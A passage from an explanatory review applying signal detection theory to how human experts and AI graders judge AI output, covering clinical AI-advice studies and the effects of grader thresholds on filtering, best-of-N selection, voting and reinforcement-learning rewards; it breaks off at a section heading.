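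Since every reading came with a suggestion, the ratings can't show how often the suggestions changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who never looked at the suggestions would still agree with most of the correct ones. Berger and colleagues had the same problem with some of their datasets and used a control group that worked without AI. They compared how many answers changed with advice to how many could have changed, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

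In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) points out that the mammogram study used a simulated AI with a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These limits matter more for the threshold than for discrimination, because radiologists who rarely see the AI make a mistake and know that a patient depends on the answer may set a very different one.

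Some readers gained little or nothing from using their own judgment, even though the AI's error rate was high. Copying every suggestion would have been right for 70% of the 40 test images. If the published rates apply to those images, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%.

### Opinions of the advice itself

Two studies also asked doctors what they thought of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with diagnostic advice, accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI and the others it came from an experienced radiologist.

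Radiologists gave lower quality ratings to advice labeled as coming from an AI. The label lowered their ratings by 0.53 points for accurate advice and about 0.38 points for inaccurate advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label therefore made radiologists more skeptical of both kinds of advice, and there was no sign that it helped them tell the two apart.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed this aversion, because the corresponding drop for the other doctors, 0.22 points, was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two drops is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the study doesn't establish that radiologists distrust AI more than other doctors do.

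The evidence that radiologists discriminated better is much firmer. When advice was labelled as coming from AI, they rated inaccurate advice 1.00 points below accurate advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.40 points below. A difference in threshold is unlikely to explain a gap two and a half times as large, because in the earlier five-point example, moving every boundary by a full standard deviation changed the gap by only about a tenth.

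The doctors' diagnoses show the same pattern. With inaccurate advice, 28% of the radiologists diagnosed both cases correctly and 28% got neither right, which implies that about 50% of their diagnoses were correct. The same calculation gives 38% for the other doctors. Accurate advice raised the radiologists' figure by 40 percentage points and the other doctors' by 38.

| Doctors | H | F | d' | c |
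|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.37 | +0.50 |
| Radiologists | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.32 | +0.65 |

The radiologists caught more of the bad advice and rejected less of the good, so extra suspicion can't explain the difference. The difference in d' is about seven times its standard error, if the diagnoses are treated as independent. The AI label had no detectable effect on either group's diagnoses. The radiologists' skepticism about AI showed in what they said about the advice but not in how they used it, so a survey of experts' attitudes may be a poor guide to their acceptance thresholds.

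In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 written cases, each with a statement such as "AI estimated malignancy risk" followed by a percentage. The cases were fictional, generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and then checked and edited by two radiologists. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable risk estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version.

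The advanced residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 90.7% of cases when the AI's estimate was suitable and 89.3% when it was misleading. The early-stage residents did so in 77.3% and 45.3% of cases. If these choices are treated as verdicts on the AI, d' is 2.6 for the advanced group and 0.6 for the early-stage group, with thresholds of about 0 and +0.4. When the AI understated the risk of a malignant case, early-stage residents chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was suitable.

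The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents' median rating was 5 for suitable estimates and 1 for misleading ones, while the early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. The advanced residents trusted the suitable estimates more and the misleading ones less, which requires better discrimination. If they had only trusted AI less, they would have rated both kinds lower. These ratings also avoid the weakness of the stand-in, because they are about the AI's estimate and not the patient.

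Residents sometimes noticed a mistake but still acted on it. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified a patient correctly despite a misleading estimate, they still let the estimate change their recommended next step. The result therefore depends on which response is used to calculate d'. Based on the BI-RADS category that residents assigned, d' is 2.2 for the advanced group and −0.1 for the early-stage group. Both values are lower than before, but the gap between the groups is about the same.

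The misleading estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the suitable ones, so the study shows that advanced residents can spot large errors but provides little evidence about subtle ones. The residents also read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves, which removed the part of the job where an AI error would be hardest to see.

### False marks on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used a commercial AI system that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The system had put at least one false mark on half of the scans. Because each radiologist rated the same spots with and without the marks, the study shows how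 the marks changed their ratings.

Without the AI's marks, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers both rated 63% of its false positives "certainly" free of an aneurysm. With the marks, that figure fell to 23% for the inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% for the very experienced ones. For the moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance.

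The equal starting point is a little misleading, because the inexperienced readers, unaided, found only 69% of the real aneurysms, compared with 94% for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers did well on the false spots partly because they were reluctant to report aneurysms at all.

With the marks, the inexperienced readers found every aneurysm, but their specificity (the share of healthy scans they cleared) fell from 81% to 66%. The marks still helped them on balance, since their d' rose from about 1.4 to about 2.6. With the marks, the very experienced readers found 97% of the aneurysms and had a specificity of 94%.

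If specificity approximates the share of false marks that readers rejected, the very experienced readers had a d' of about 3.2 when judging the marks, and the inexperienced readers had about 2.6. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.8, which is large because both groups accepted nearly all the true marks. Rates this close to the limit make the comparison weak, as they did for the language models that Chen and colleagues tested.

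The readers' comments show a cause of leniency unrelated to what they believed. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. In the formula for the best threshold, their penalty for dismissing a true mark would be far larger than their penalty for pursuing a false one. A researcher who saw only their follow-up orders might conclude that they couldn't recognize a false mark.

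### Clinicians who were no better at the task

In all of these studies, the more experienced group was also better at the underlying task. That was apparently not the case in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians read children's medical records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. Eleven had completed their medical training and ten had not. Each clinician read four records, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviors and suggested a diagnosis. Without the software, the trained clinicians were right 68% of the time and the trainees 65%.

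| Clinicians | Right when software was right | Right when software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Trained | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

Trained clinicians were far better at catching the software's errors, but they also did somewhat worse when the software was right, which is the pattern expected from a shift in threshold. Leroy and colleagues found only one significant result for accuracy, this interaction between training and the software's correctness. Better discrimination would have raised overall accuracy, but training had no significant overall effect.

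With the log-linear correction, c is +0.87 for the trainees and −0.11 for the trained clinicians, a difference of almost two standard errors. The trained clinicians' d' is about 1.3 higher, with a standard error of about 1.1 on the difference. The data therefore suggest a difference in threshold but don't rule out a large difference in discrimination. Leroy and colleagues interpret the pattern as healthy skepticism that could sometimes go too far.

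All ten decisions made with a wrong suggestion concerned two children. One child's records contained a sentence, left in by accident, stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that the child did not. A clinician who noticed that sentence would have known that the software was wrong without any expertise in autism. Four of the trained clinicians' six decisions concerned this child, and two of those four were right.

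*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found another sign of skepticism among experts. Examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI had agreed with the correct one. Non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion. Both comparisons cover only correct suggestions, so they can't separate skepticism from poor discrimination.

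### The same people with and without the knowledge

Experts and novices differ in age, confidence and much else besides knowledge. To avoid this problem, Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared each person's judgments of familiar and unfamiliar digits. They showed 96 native English speakers how a neural network had classified handwritten digits. Half were the familiar 0 to 9, and half were from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Each classification came with three similar examples that had influenced it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each classification was correct.

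Ford and Keane counted a rating of 1 or 2 as identifying an error and a rating of 4 or 5 as identifying a correct classification, and left out ratings of 3.

| Digits | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.1 | +0.73 |
| Familiar | 0.77 | <0.01 | 3.4 | +0.98 |

Familiarity raised the catch rate from 43% to 77% and almost eliminated false rejections, from 109 of 1,097 to 4 of 1,144. A change of threshold can't produce that combination. If anything, people were more lenient with the digits they knew. They reported about the same trust in the system for familiar and unfamiliar digits, so their trust didn't reflect how well they could check its answers.

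This clearly shows that knowing a subject improves discrimination, but the study has two weaknesses. The errors on the Kannada digits may have been subtler, although the researchers matched the two sets on a measure of visual similarity. Leaving out the middle ratings also removed many of the cases where people were unsure. The Kannada errors had an average rating of 3.15, close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were often undecided rather than fooled. If they had to answer yes or no, their threshold might look quite different.

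### Experts without a comparison group

Some studies measure how often experts accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones, but don't include non-experts. These studies can show how well experts judge AI output and how strict they are, but not whether expertise is the reason.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI judge that scores educational videos. The experts first scored 12 videos on 10 qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong and to verify its work, but not that anyone had planted errors.

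If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and rejected 10% of the scores that were close to correct. These rates give a d' of 1.13 and a c of +0.72. Dong and colleagues also report an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, which corresponds to a d' of 1.05. The two d' values come from different features of the data, so their similarity suggests that the equal-width model fits reasonably well here.

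The experts' threshold was lenient, even though they had been warned and had already committed to their own scores. It was not necessarily too lenient. About a quarter of the outputs in this comparison were wrong, and with a d' of 1.13, a threshold of about +1.0 would have produced the most correct verdicts. The experts were slightly stricter than that.

The experts' catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for scores off by two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. With false rejections at 10%, those rates correspond to d' values of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.4. The experts also caught a larger share of the overly generous planted scores (51%) than of the overly harsh ones (40%). The same 12 people would have looked like better judges in a study that planted only large errors or only overly generous scores.

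The experts seldom changed their own scores when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 17% of their scores where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. If the study had recorded only revisions, as many studies of AI advice do, the experts would have seemed almost unable to tell right AI answers from wrong ones.

The answer key for these figures is less reliable than it appears. One researcher set the correct scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and the study kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video. The study also defined "expert" loosely, requiring a university degree and some teaching experience. All 12 experts, on first viewing, accepted the explanation in a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, while the AI judge caught the mistake. One expert admitted to not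 knowing enough biology to judge.

Software maintainers, who decide what code enters a shared project, were skeptical graders in a March 2026 review. Four maintainers of three open-source projects examined proposed fixes without being told who or what had written them. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They also examined 31 AI-written fixes, covering 27 problems, that had failed automated tests, and judged a fix valid for only one of those problems. Counting each problem as one verdict gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about −0.6.

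These numbers are fragile. The failing fixes were few and were not a random sample. Humans wrote all the correct fixes and AI wrote all the failing ones, so a difference in style could have helped the maintainers tell them apart. Most importantly, the maintainers were judging more than whether the code worked. They rejected many fixes because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. Rejecting working but untidy code is a false rejection only if "correct" means only that the code works.

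The choice of answer key changes the result. Maintainers accepted a third to a half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. If all the fixes that passed count as correct, d' falls to between 1.2 and 1.6, and c falls to between −0.8 and −1.0. The maintainers then look less discerning and more suspicious, although their verdicts are the same.

The signs of c in these two studies may be opposite because the stakes differed, so they don't show that teachers are more trusting than programmers. Marking disagreement with a video score has no consequences, while a maintainer who accepts poor code has to deal with it afterwards. Novices might have set the same thresholds as the experts in each situation.

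### Answers from chatbots

Doctors have also tested chatbots that answer open-ended questions, but those experiments are less informative about discrimination. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have rejected or never obtained a lot of correct advice. The trial did not measure whether they were too skeptical of it, unable to recognize when it was right, or bad at asking for it.

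In another trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the chatbot's suggestions contained serious planted errors in half the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the group whose suggestions had no planted errors. The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but it included no untrained physicians or non-physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course or the physicians' medical knowledge gave them any protection.

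*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports how often people accepted correct and incorrect chatbot answers. Showing users the model's reasoning made them more likely to call an answer correct whether it was or not, which is the kind of threshold shift described in the previous section. People who saw only the answer accepted the most wrong ones, and the study suggests that they knew too little about the subject to tell the difference. Testing that explanation would require experts to judge the same answers.

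### Six comparisons

Six of these studies compare people with more and less expertise and give usable rates for both correct and incorrect AI output. The table shows how the catch rate, false rejection rate, d' and c differ between the least and most expert groups.

| Study | H | F | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 20% → 46% | 20% → 18% | +0.8 | −0.3 |
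| Gaube and colleagues | 38% → 50% | 25% → 10% | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 45% → 89% | 23% → 9% | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 66% → 94% | 0% → 3% | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Leroy and colleagues | 0% → 67% | 31% → 44% | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| Ford and Keane | 43% → 77% | 10% → <1% | +2.3 | +0.2 |

The more expert group caught more errors in all six studies. In five, it rejected a similar or smaller share of correct output than the less expert group did. The exception is the autism study, where the trained clinicians were no better at the task without AI and only ten decisions involved wrong suggestions. In four studies (all but the autism and aneurysm studies), the more expert group's advantage in discrimination is too large to be plausibly explained by rejecting more of everything.

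The thresholds are less consistent. Measured by c, experts were stricter in four studies and slightly more lenient in two, and part of their apparent strictness comes from better discrimination, as with Expert B. There is little evidence here that experts are generally suspicious of AI, apart from the lower ratings radiologists gave to advice labeled as AI.

Five of the six studies are about medical decisions, and none involves legal arguments, mathematical proofs or code. Most used deliberate and often large errors, which are easier to catch than the plausible mistakes of a good model. Only Ford and Keane asked people directly whether the AI was correct, and the expertise they tested was the ability to read ordinary numerals.

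## When verdicts are used to compare, filter or select answers

Developers use graders' judgments to decide which of two answers is better, which answers to train a model on, and which of many attempts to submit. The novice and Expert A discriminate equally well, so only their thresholds can make one more useful than the other. Thresholds make no difference when each grader compares two answers side by side, but they matter a lot when graders filter answers or select one from many.

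### Picking the better of two answers

Suppose a grader sees one correct answer and one wrong answer and has to pick the better one. The grader picks whichever looks less wrong, which requires no cut-off. On average, the wrong answer looks worse by d'. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so if the two vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The grader is right whenever the wrong answer looks worse, which happens with probability

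accuracy = Φ(d' / √2).

The novice and Expert A both get 76% of pairs right, and Expert B gets 92%.

These figures equal the graders' AUC values, and this equality doesn't depend on bell curves. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, credit the general result to a 1964 paper by David Green. They also examine A′, a popular shortcut that estimates AUC from a single pair of H and F. It gives 0.77 for the novice and Expert A and 0.90 for Expert B, close to their AUC values. Macmillan and Creelman show that A′ makes assumptions about the shape of the curves, although many researchers chose it because they believed it made none.

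Comparisons may be more accurate than the formula suggests, because anything that affects both impressions equally cancels out. For example, a grader in a harsh mood may think worse of both answers. If the two impressions have a correlation of 0.5, the novice's accuracy rises from 76% to 84%.

Graders can still favor one position, such as the answer shown first. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this position bias, as opposed to the criterion bias that affects judgments of single items. If the novice favors the first answer by one standard deviation, accuracy is 92% when the correct answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 71% on average. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

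Developers can cause the same loss by building pairs from answers that different graders rated separately. Suppose the novice rates one answer, Expert A rates the other, and the developer picks the one with the higher rating. Because the novice is more lenient by about one standard deviation, the developer picks the correct answer 92% of the time if the novice rated it, but only 50% of the time if Expert A did. Developers can avoid this by comparing only ratings from the same grader.

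Thresholds also matter if graders can answer "both bad", because they must then decide whether the better answer is good enough. Suppose they choose this option whenever they would have rejected each answer on its own. If both answers are wrong, the novice chooses it 25% of the time (H²) and each expert 71%. If one answer is correct, the novice wrongly dismisses the pair 8% of the time (H × F) and Expert B 13%. Expert A's skepticism had no effect on a forced choice, but here it leads Expert A to dismiss 42% of these pairs.

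An "about equal" option needs a cut-off too, for how different the answers must look before the grader picks one.

### Filtering answers for training

Developers often have a model generate many answers, keep the ones a grader accepts, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on those. If p is the share of generated answers that are correct, the grader accepts a share p(1 − F) of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − p)(1 − H) that are wrong. Adding them gives the yield, the share of all answers that the grader accepts:

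yield = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H).

Purity is the share of the accepted answers that are correct:

purity = p(1 − F) / yield.

The table shows the results when half of the generated answers are correct.

| Grader | Purity | Yield | Answers graded to keep 1,000 correct ones | Wrong answers also kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63% | 67% | 2,400 | 600 |
| Expert A | 76% | 33% | 4,000 | 320 |
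| Expert B | 84% | 50% | 2,400 | 190 |

Expert A's training set has a larger share of correct answers than the novice's, although Expert A is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But Expert A has to grade 4,000 answers to keep 1,000 correct ones, while the novice has to grade only 2,400. The extra grading may be worthwhile if answers and grading are cheap, but expert time usually isn't cheap.

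Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyze a system that generates answers until a grader accepts one. When nothing limits how far the output may differ from the original model's, their result rearranges to

purity = p + p(1 − p) × J / yield.

The novice and Expert A have the same J, 0.34, so Expert A's higher purity comes entirely from accepting fewer answers. Expert B's J is twice as large. To match Expert B's purity of 84%, Expert A would have to accept only about 15% of answers, while Expert B accepts 50%.

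Purity also depends on how hard the questions are. If only 10% of the answers to a hard question are correct, purity falls to 26% for Expert A and 37% for Expert B, so most of the accepted answers are wrong. More of the training set also comes from easy questions. Expert A accepts 47% of the answers to a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, but only 19% of the answers to one it gets right 10% of the time.

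The correct answers that graders reject are the ones that look wrong. Some are badly written, but others may use an unfamiliar method or reach a surprising conclusion. Suppose one correct answer in ten is unusual in this way and looks as bad to Expert A as a typical wrong answer. Expert A accepts 16% of the unusual answers and 50% of the other correct ones, so unusual answers make up 10% of the correct answers before filtering and 3% after. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted mix exactly and the developers repeat the process twice more, the share falls below 0.5%. The novice's filter reduces the share more slowly, from 10% to 6% in the first round.

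A developer who looks only at purity won't notice this loss. How much it harms the model depends on whether the model would learn something from the unusual answers that it wouldn't learn from ordinary ones, which these formulas can't measure. Improving discrimination is a safer remedy than grading more leniently, which would also let in more wrong answers. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) similarly points out that choosing the most common answer among many samples can miss a correct answer that the model rarely gives, while a strong grader can recognize it.

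### Selecting one answer from many

Instead of training on the accepted answers, a developer can have the model attempt a question N times and submit one of the accepted attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this succeeds when the system picks an accepted answer at random and counts it as a failure if there is none. In the terms used here, for a single question,

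success = purity × [1 − (1 − yield)^N].

The expression in brackets is the chance that the grader accepts at least one of the N answers. An accepted answer is then correct with a probability equal to the purity. The formula assumes that the attempts at a question are independent of each other. With half of the answers correct, the three graders succeed this often:

| Grader | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Unlimited |
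|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 42% | 56% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Expert A | 25% | 42% | 60% | 73% | 76% |
| Expert B | 42% | 63% | 79% | 84% | 84% |

With only one attempt, all three do worse than submitting the answer unread, which succeeds 50% of the time. Rejecting a wrong answer gains nothing when there is no other answer to submit, and rejecting a correct one turns a success into a failure. Expert A's skepticism does the most harm with one attempt, but Expert A does better than the novice with five or more.

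Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, using an AI grader that scored proposed fixes. With one attempt per problem, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planning method learned from a small set of labelled problems. It used no grader for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

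As N grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1, so success approaches the purity and more attempts can't raise it above that. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced at least one correct answer to 98% of a set of math problems, but its most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time.

The success rate for a whole test is the average of the formula's results for each question. Applying the formula to the average difficulty instead overestimates it. The same model was correct on 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

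### Where the ROC curve matters most

If attempts are almost free, a low yield is no obstacle, so a grader can be very strict. Purity can be written in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds before grading × (1 − F) / (1 − H).

The best threshold is then the one with the highest ratio of correct answers accepted to wrong answers accepted. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, plot these two acceptance rates as an ROC curve. As the grader becomes stricter, both rates approach zero and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at that end, m. Dorner and colleagues prove that success then approaches

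mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Accuracy has the same limit whether the system submits the first answer above a strict threshold or the highest-scoring of many answers. When attempts are limited, using a threshold does at least as well as picking the highest score if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter as the grader becomes more lenient. For example, Expert A accepts one answer in three on average, and 76% of the accepted answers are right. With the same discrimination, the highest-scoring of three answers is right only 69% of the time.

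Which part of the curve matters depends on the number of attempts. With two attempts, the whole curve matters, because submitting the better-looking answer succeeds with probability p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC. This is 63% for both the novice and Expert A and 71% for Expert B.

In the equal-width model, the slope m is infinite. Even the novice could reach almost perfect purity by accepting only the very best-looking answers. Real graders probably can't, because some wrong answers look as good as any correct one. The earlier example of unequal widths, in which impressions of the signal vary 1.5 times as much, shows what can happen instead if half of the answers are correct:

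| Yield | Purity |
|---|---|
| 33% | 76% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 1.6% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

Beyond a certain point, being stricter makes this grader less reliable, because wrong answers make up a growing share of those it scores highest. Dorner and colleagues prove that generating more attempts and submitting the highest-scoring one can reduce accuracy only if the grader's ROC curve is not concave, as in this example.

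Neither a single pair of H and F measured at an ordinary threshold nor a grader's success with a few attempts per problem gives information about this end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3 models of two sizes grade answers to grade-school math problems. The two did equally well as graders when there were few attempts per problem, but one did clearly better when there were more.

Iyengar reports a similarly surprising result with a score that combines many weak AI graders. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when AI judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge's verdicts (46–49%).

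### Keeping scores instead of verdicts

When graders give scores, developers can choose the threshold later and change it for each use. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a grader that estimates the probability that each answer is correct. They used the estimates to select the best of up to 64 answers and to stop generating once an answer scored above a threshold. A higher threshold favors accuracy over speed.

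Yes-or-no labels don't allow this. Suppose a developer has only Expert A's verdicts and wants fewer false rejections. Accepting a random 68% of the rejected answers lowers F from 0.50 to 0.16, the novice's rate, but it also lowers H from 0.84 to 0.27. If Expert A had given scores, a more lenient cut-off could have lowered F to 0.16 while lowering H only to 0.50.

Scores are also easier to adjust when the model that generates the answers changes. Iyengar tested 19 reward models (AI models trained to score answers) on answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from the larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected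 by chance. Fixed software tests have no threshold to reset. On one set of programming problems, they passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

### Checking graders with known answers

Developers can measure each grader's H and F by mixing in answers known to be correct or wrong. With 20 of each kind, the novice's c has a standard error of about 0.22, small enough to detect the 0.99 difference between the novice and Expert A. The known answers have to resemble the others, and graders must not be able to recognize them. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses this approach with reward models, setting each threshold so that a chosen share of known wrong answers passes and then measuring the acceptance rates on new problems.

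Knowing H and F helps even if the grader never changes. If the novice accepts 67% of a set of answers and Expert A accepts 33%, they seem to disagree about how many are correct. But the true share is

p = [acceptance rate − (1 − H)] / J,

which is 50% for both.

Individual verdicts also become easier to interpret. When half the answers in a set are correct, an answer that Expert A accepts is correct 76% of the time, compared with 63% for one that the novice accepts. The novice's rejections are more reliable than Expert A's, at 76% right compared with 63%, because the novice rejects only answers that look quite bad.

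Pooling the two graders' verdicts discards this information. If the novice and Expert A each grade half of the answers, the accepted answers have a purity of 67% and a yield of 50%. A single grader with the same discrimination and a steady neutral threshold would reach a purity of 69% at the same yield. The loss is small here, but it grows with the difference between the graders' thresholds. Developers can reduce it by recording who gave each verdict.

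### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each grader's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It works because graders who can recognize wrong answers tend to reject the same ones.

Suppose the novice and both experts grade the same 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows how many answers both graders in each pair would reject, compared with the number expected if their verdicts were unrelated.

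| Pair | Both reject | Expected if unrelated | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and Expert A | 250 | 221 | 29 |
| Novice and Expert B | 223 | 165 | 58 |
| Expert A and Expert B | 393 | 335 | 58 |

The excess, as a share of all answers, equals p(1 − p) times the product of the two graders' J values. The pairs that include Expert B have twice the excess of the pair that doesn't, so we can infer without an answer key that Expert B's J is twice that of each of the other graders.

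Dawid and Skene's method uses the full pattern of verdicts to estimate H and F for every grader, along with p. It starts from a rough guess about which answers are wrong, such as the majority verdict, and repeats two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as an answer key and estimate p and each grader's H and F. An answer that is 80% likely to be wrong counts as 0.8 of a wrong answer and 0.2 of a correct one.
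2. Use those estimates to update the probability that each answer is wrong. Start from the odds (1 − p)/p, then multiply by H/F for each grader who rejected the answer and by (1 − H)/(1 − F) for each who accepted it.

The process stops when the estimates no longer change. It needs at least three graders who have judged overlapping sets of answers. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers, enough to match the seven unknowns (three values of H, three of F, and p). Two graders give only three independent numbers, which is too few for the five unknowns.

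The method also assumes that most graders do better than chance. Without this assumption, it could swap "correct" and "wrong" throughout and fit the verdicts equally well.

The hardest assumption to meet is that graders' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct. If several graders make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right and counts the one who noticed the mistake as wrong. In the study by Dong and colleagues, all 12 teachers accepted a faulty biology explanation that the AI judge objected to. The method would have marked the explanation as correct and counted the AI judge's objection as a false rejection.

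The method also requires each grader's H and F to stay the same from answer to answer, but some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Statisticians have extended the method to allow for this. Iyengar tried a related model that estimates how lenient each AI judge is and how deceptive each answer is. It helped decide how many verdicts to collect, but it predicted two to three times the actual improvement in success from extra verdicts on GPQA. Such errors can be found with a modest number of answers whose correctness is known.

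### Combining several graders

Moving a threshold or correcting for error rates leaves a grader's discrimination unchanged. Combining several graders can improve discrimination if they make different mistakes. Three graders with a d' of 0.99 and neutral thresholds each catch 69% of wrong answers and falsely reject 31% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 77% and falsely rejects 23%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.49. Averaging their scores instead of counting votes raises d' to 1.71, because votes don't record how bad each answer looked.

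Shared errors limit the gain from averaging. If the three graders' impressions of each answer have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them gives a d' of only 1.21. Adding more graders with the same correlation can't raise d' above 1.40, the value two independent graders would reach.

Asking one model to check its own work repeatedly is an extreme case of shared errors. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models ranked their own solutions to math and programming problems. More checking made the rankings more consistent and, at first, more accurate, but they eventually stopped improving, and some wrong solutions still scored above correct ones.

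Different AI models can share errors too. Iyengar compared a single verdict from one of eight AI judges, chosen at random, with the majority of nine such verdicts. Voting raises purity only if it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but the acceptance of wrong ones rose proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%, so purity fell. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority often accepted wrong answers too.

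These rates imply that voting raised d' from about 1.47 to 1.61 and c from +0.75 to +0.89 (calculated here). The panel discriminated slightly better than a single judge, but it was also more lenient, which canceled the benefit. The pooled rates mix easy and hard problems, but Iyengar's per-problem measurements also showed almost no change in purity.

Voting worked much better on GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less. It reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, using nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

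## When verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning

A developer who filters answers for training uses only the ones a grader accepts, while reinforcement learning also uses the rejected ones. The model attempts a question many times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. If the reward is a grader's verdict, the model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts.

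A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected).
3. The training software calculates each answer's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

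If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

### What J does to learning

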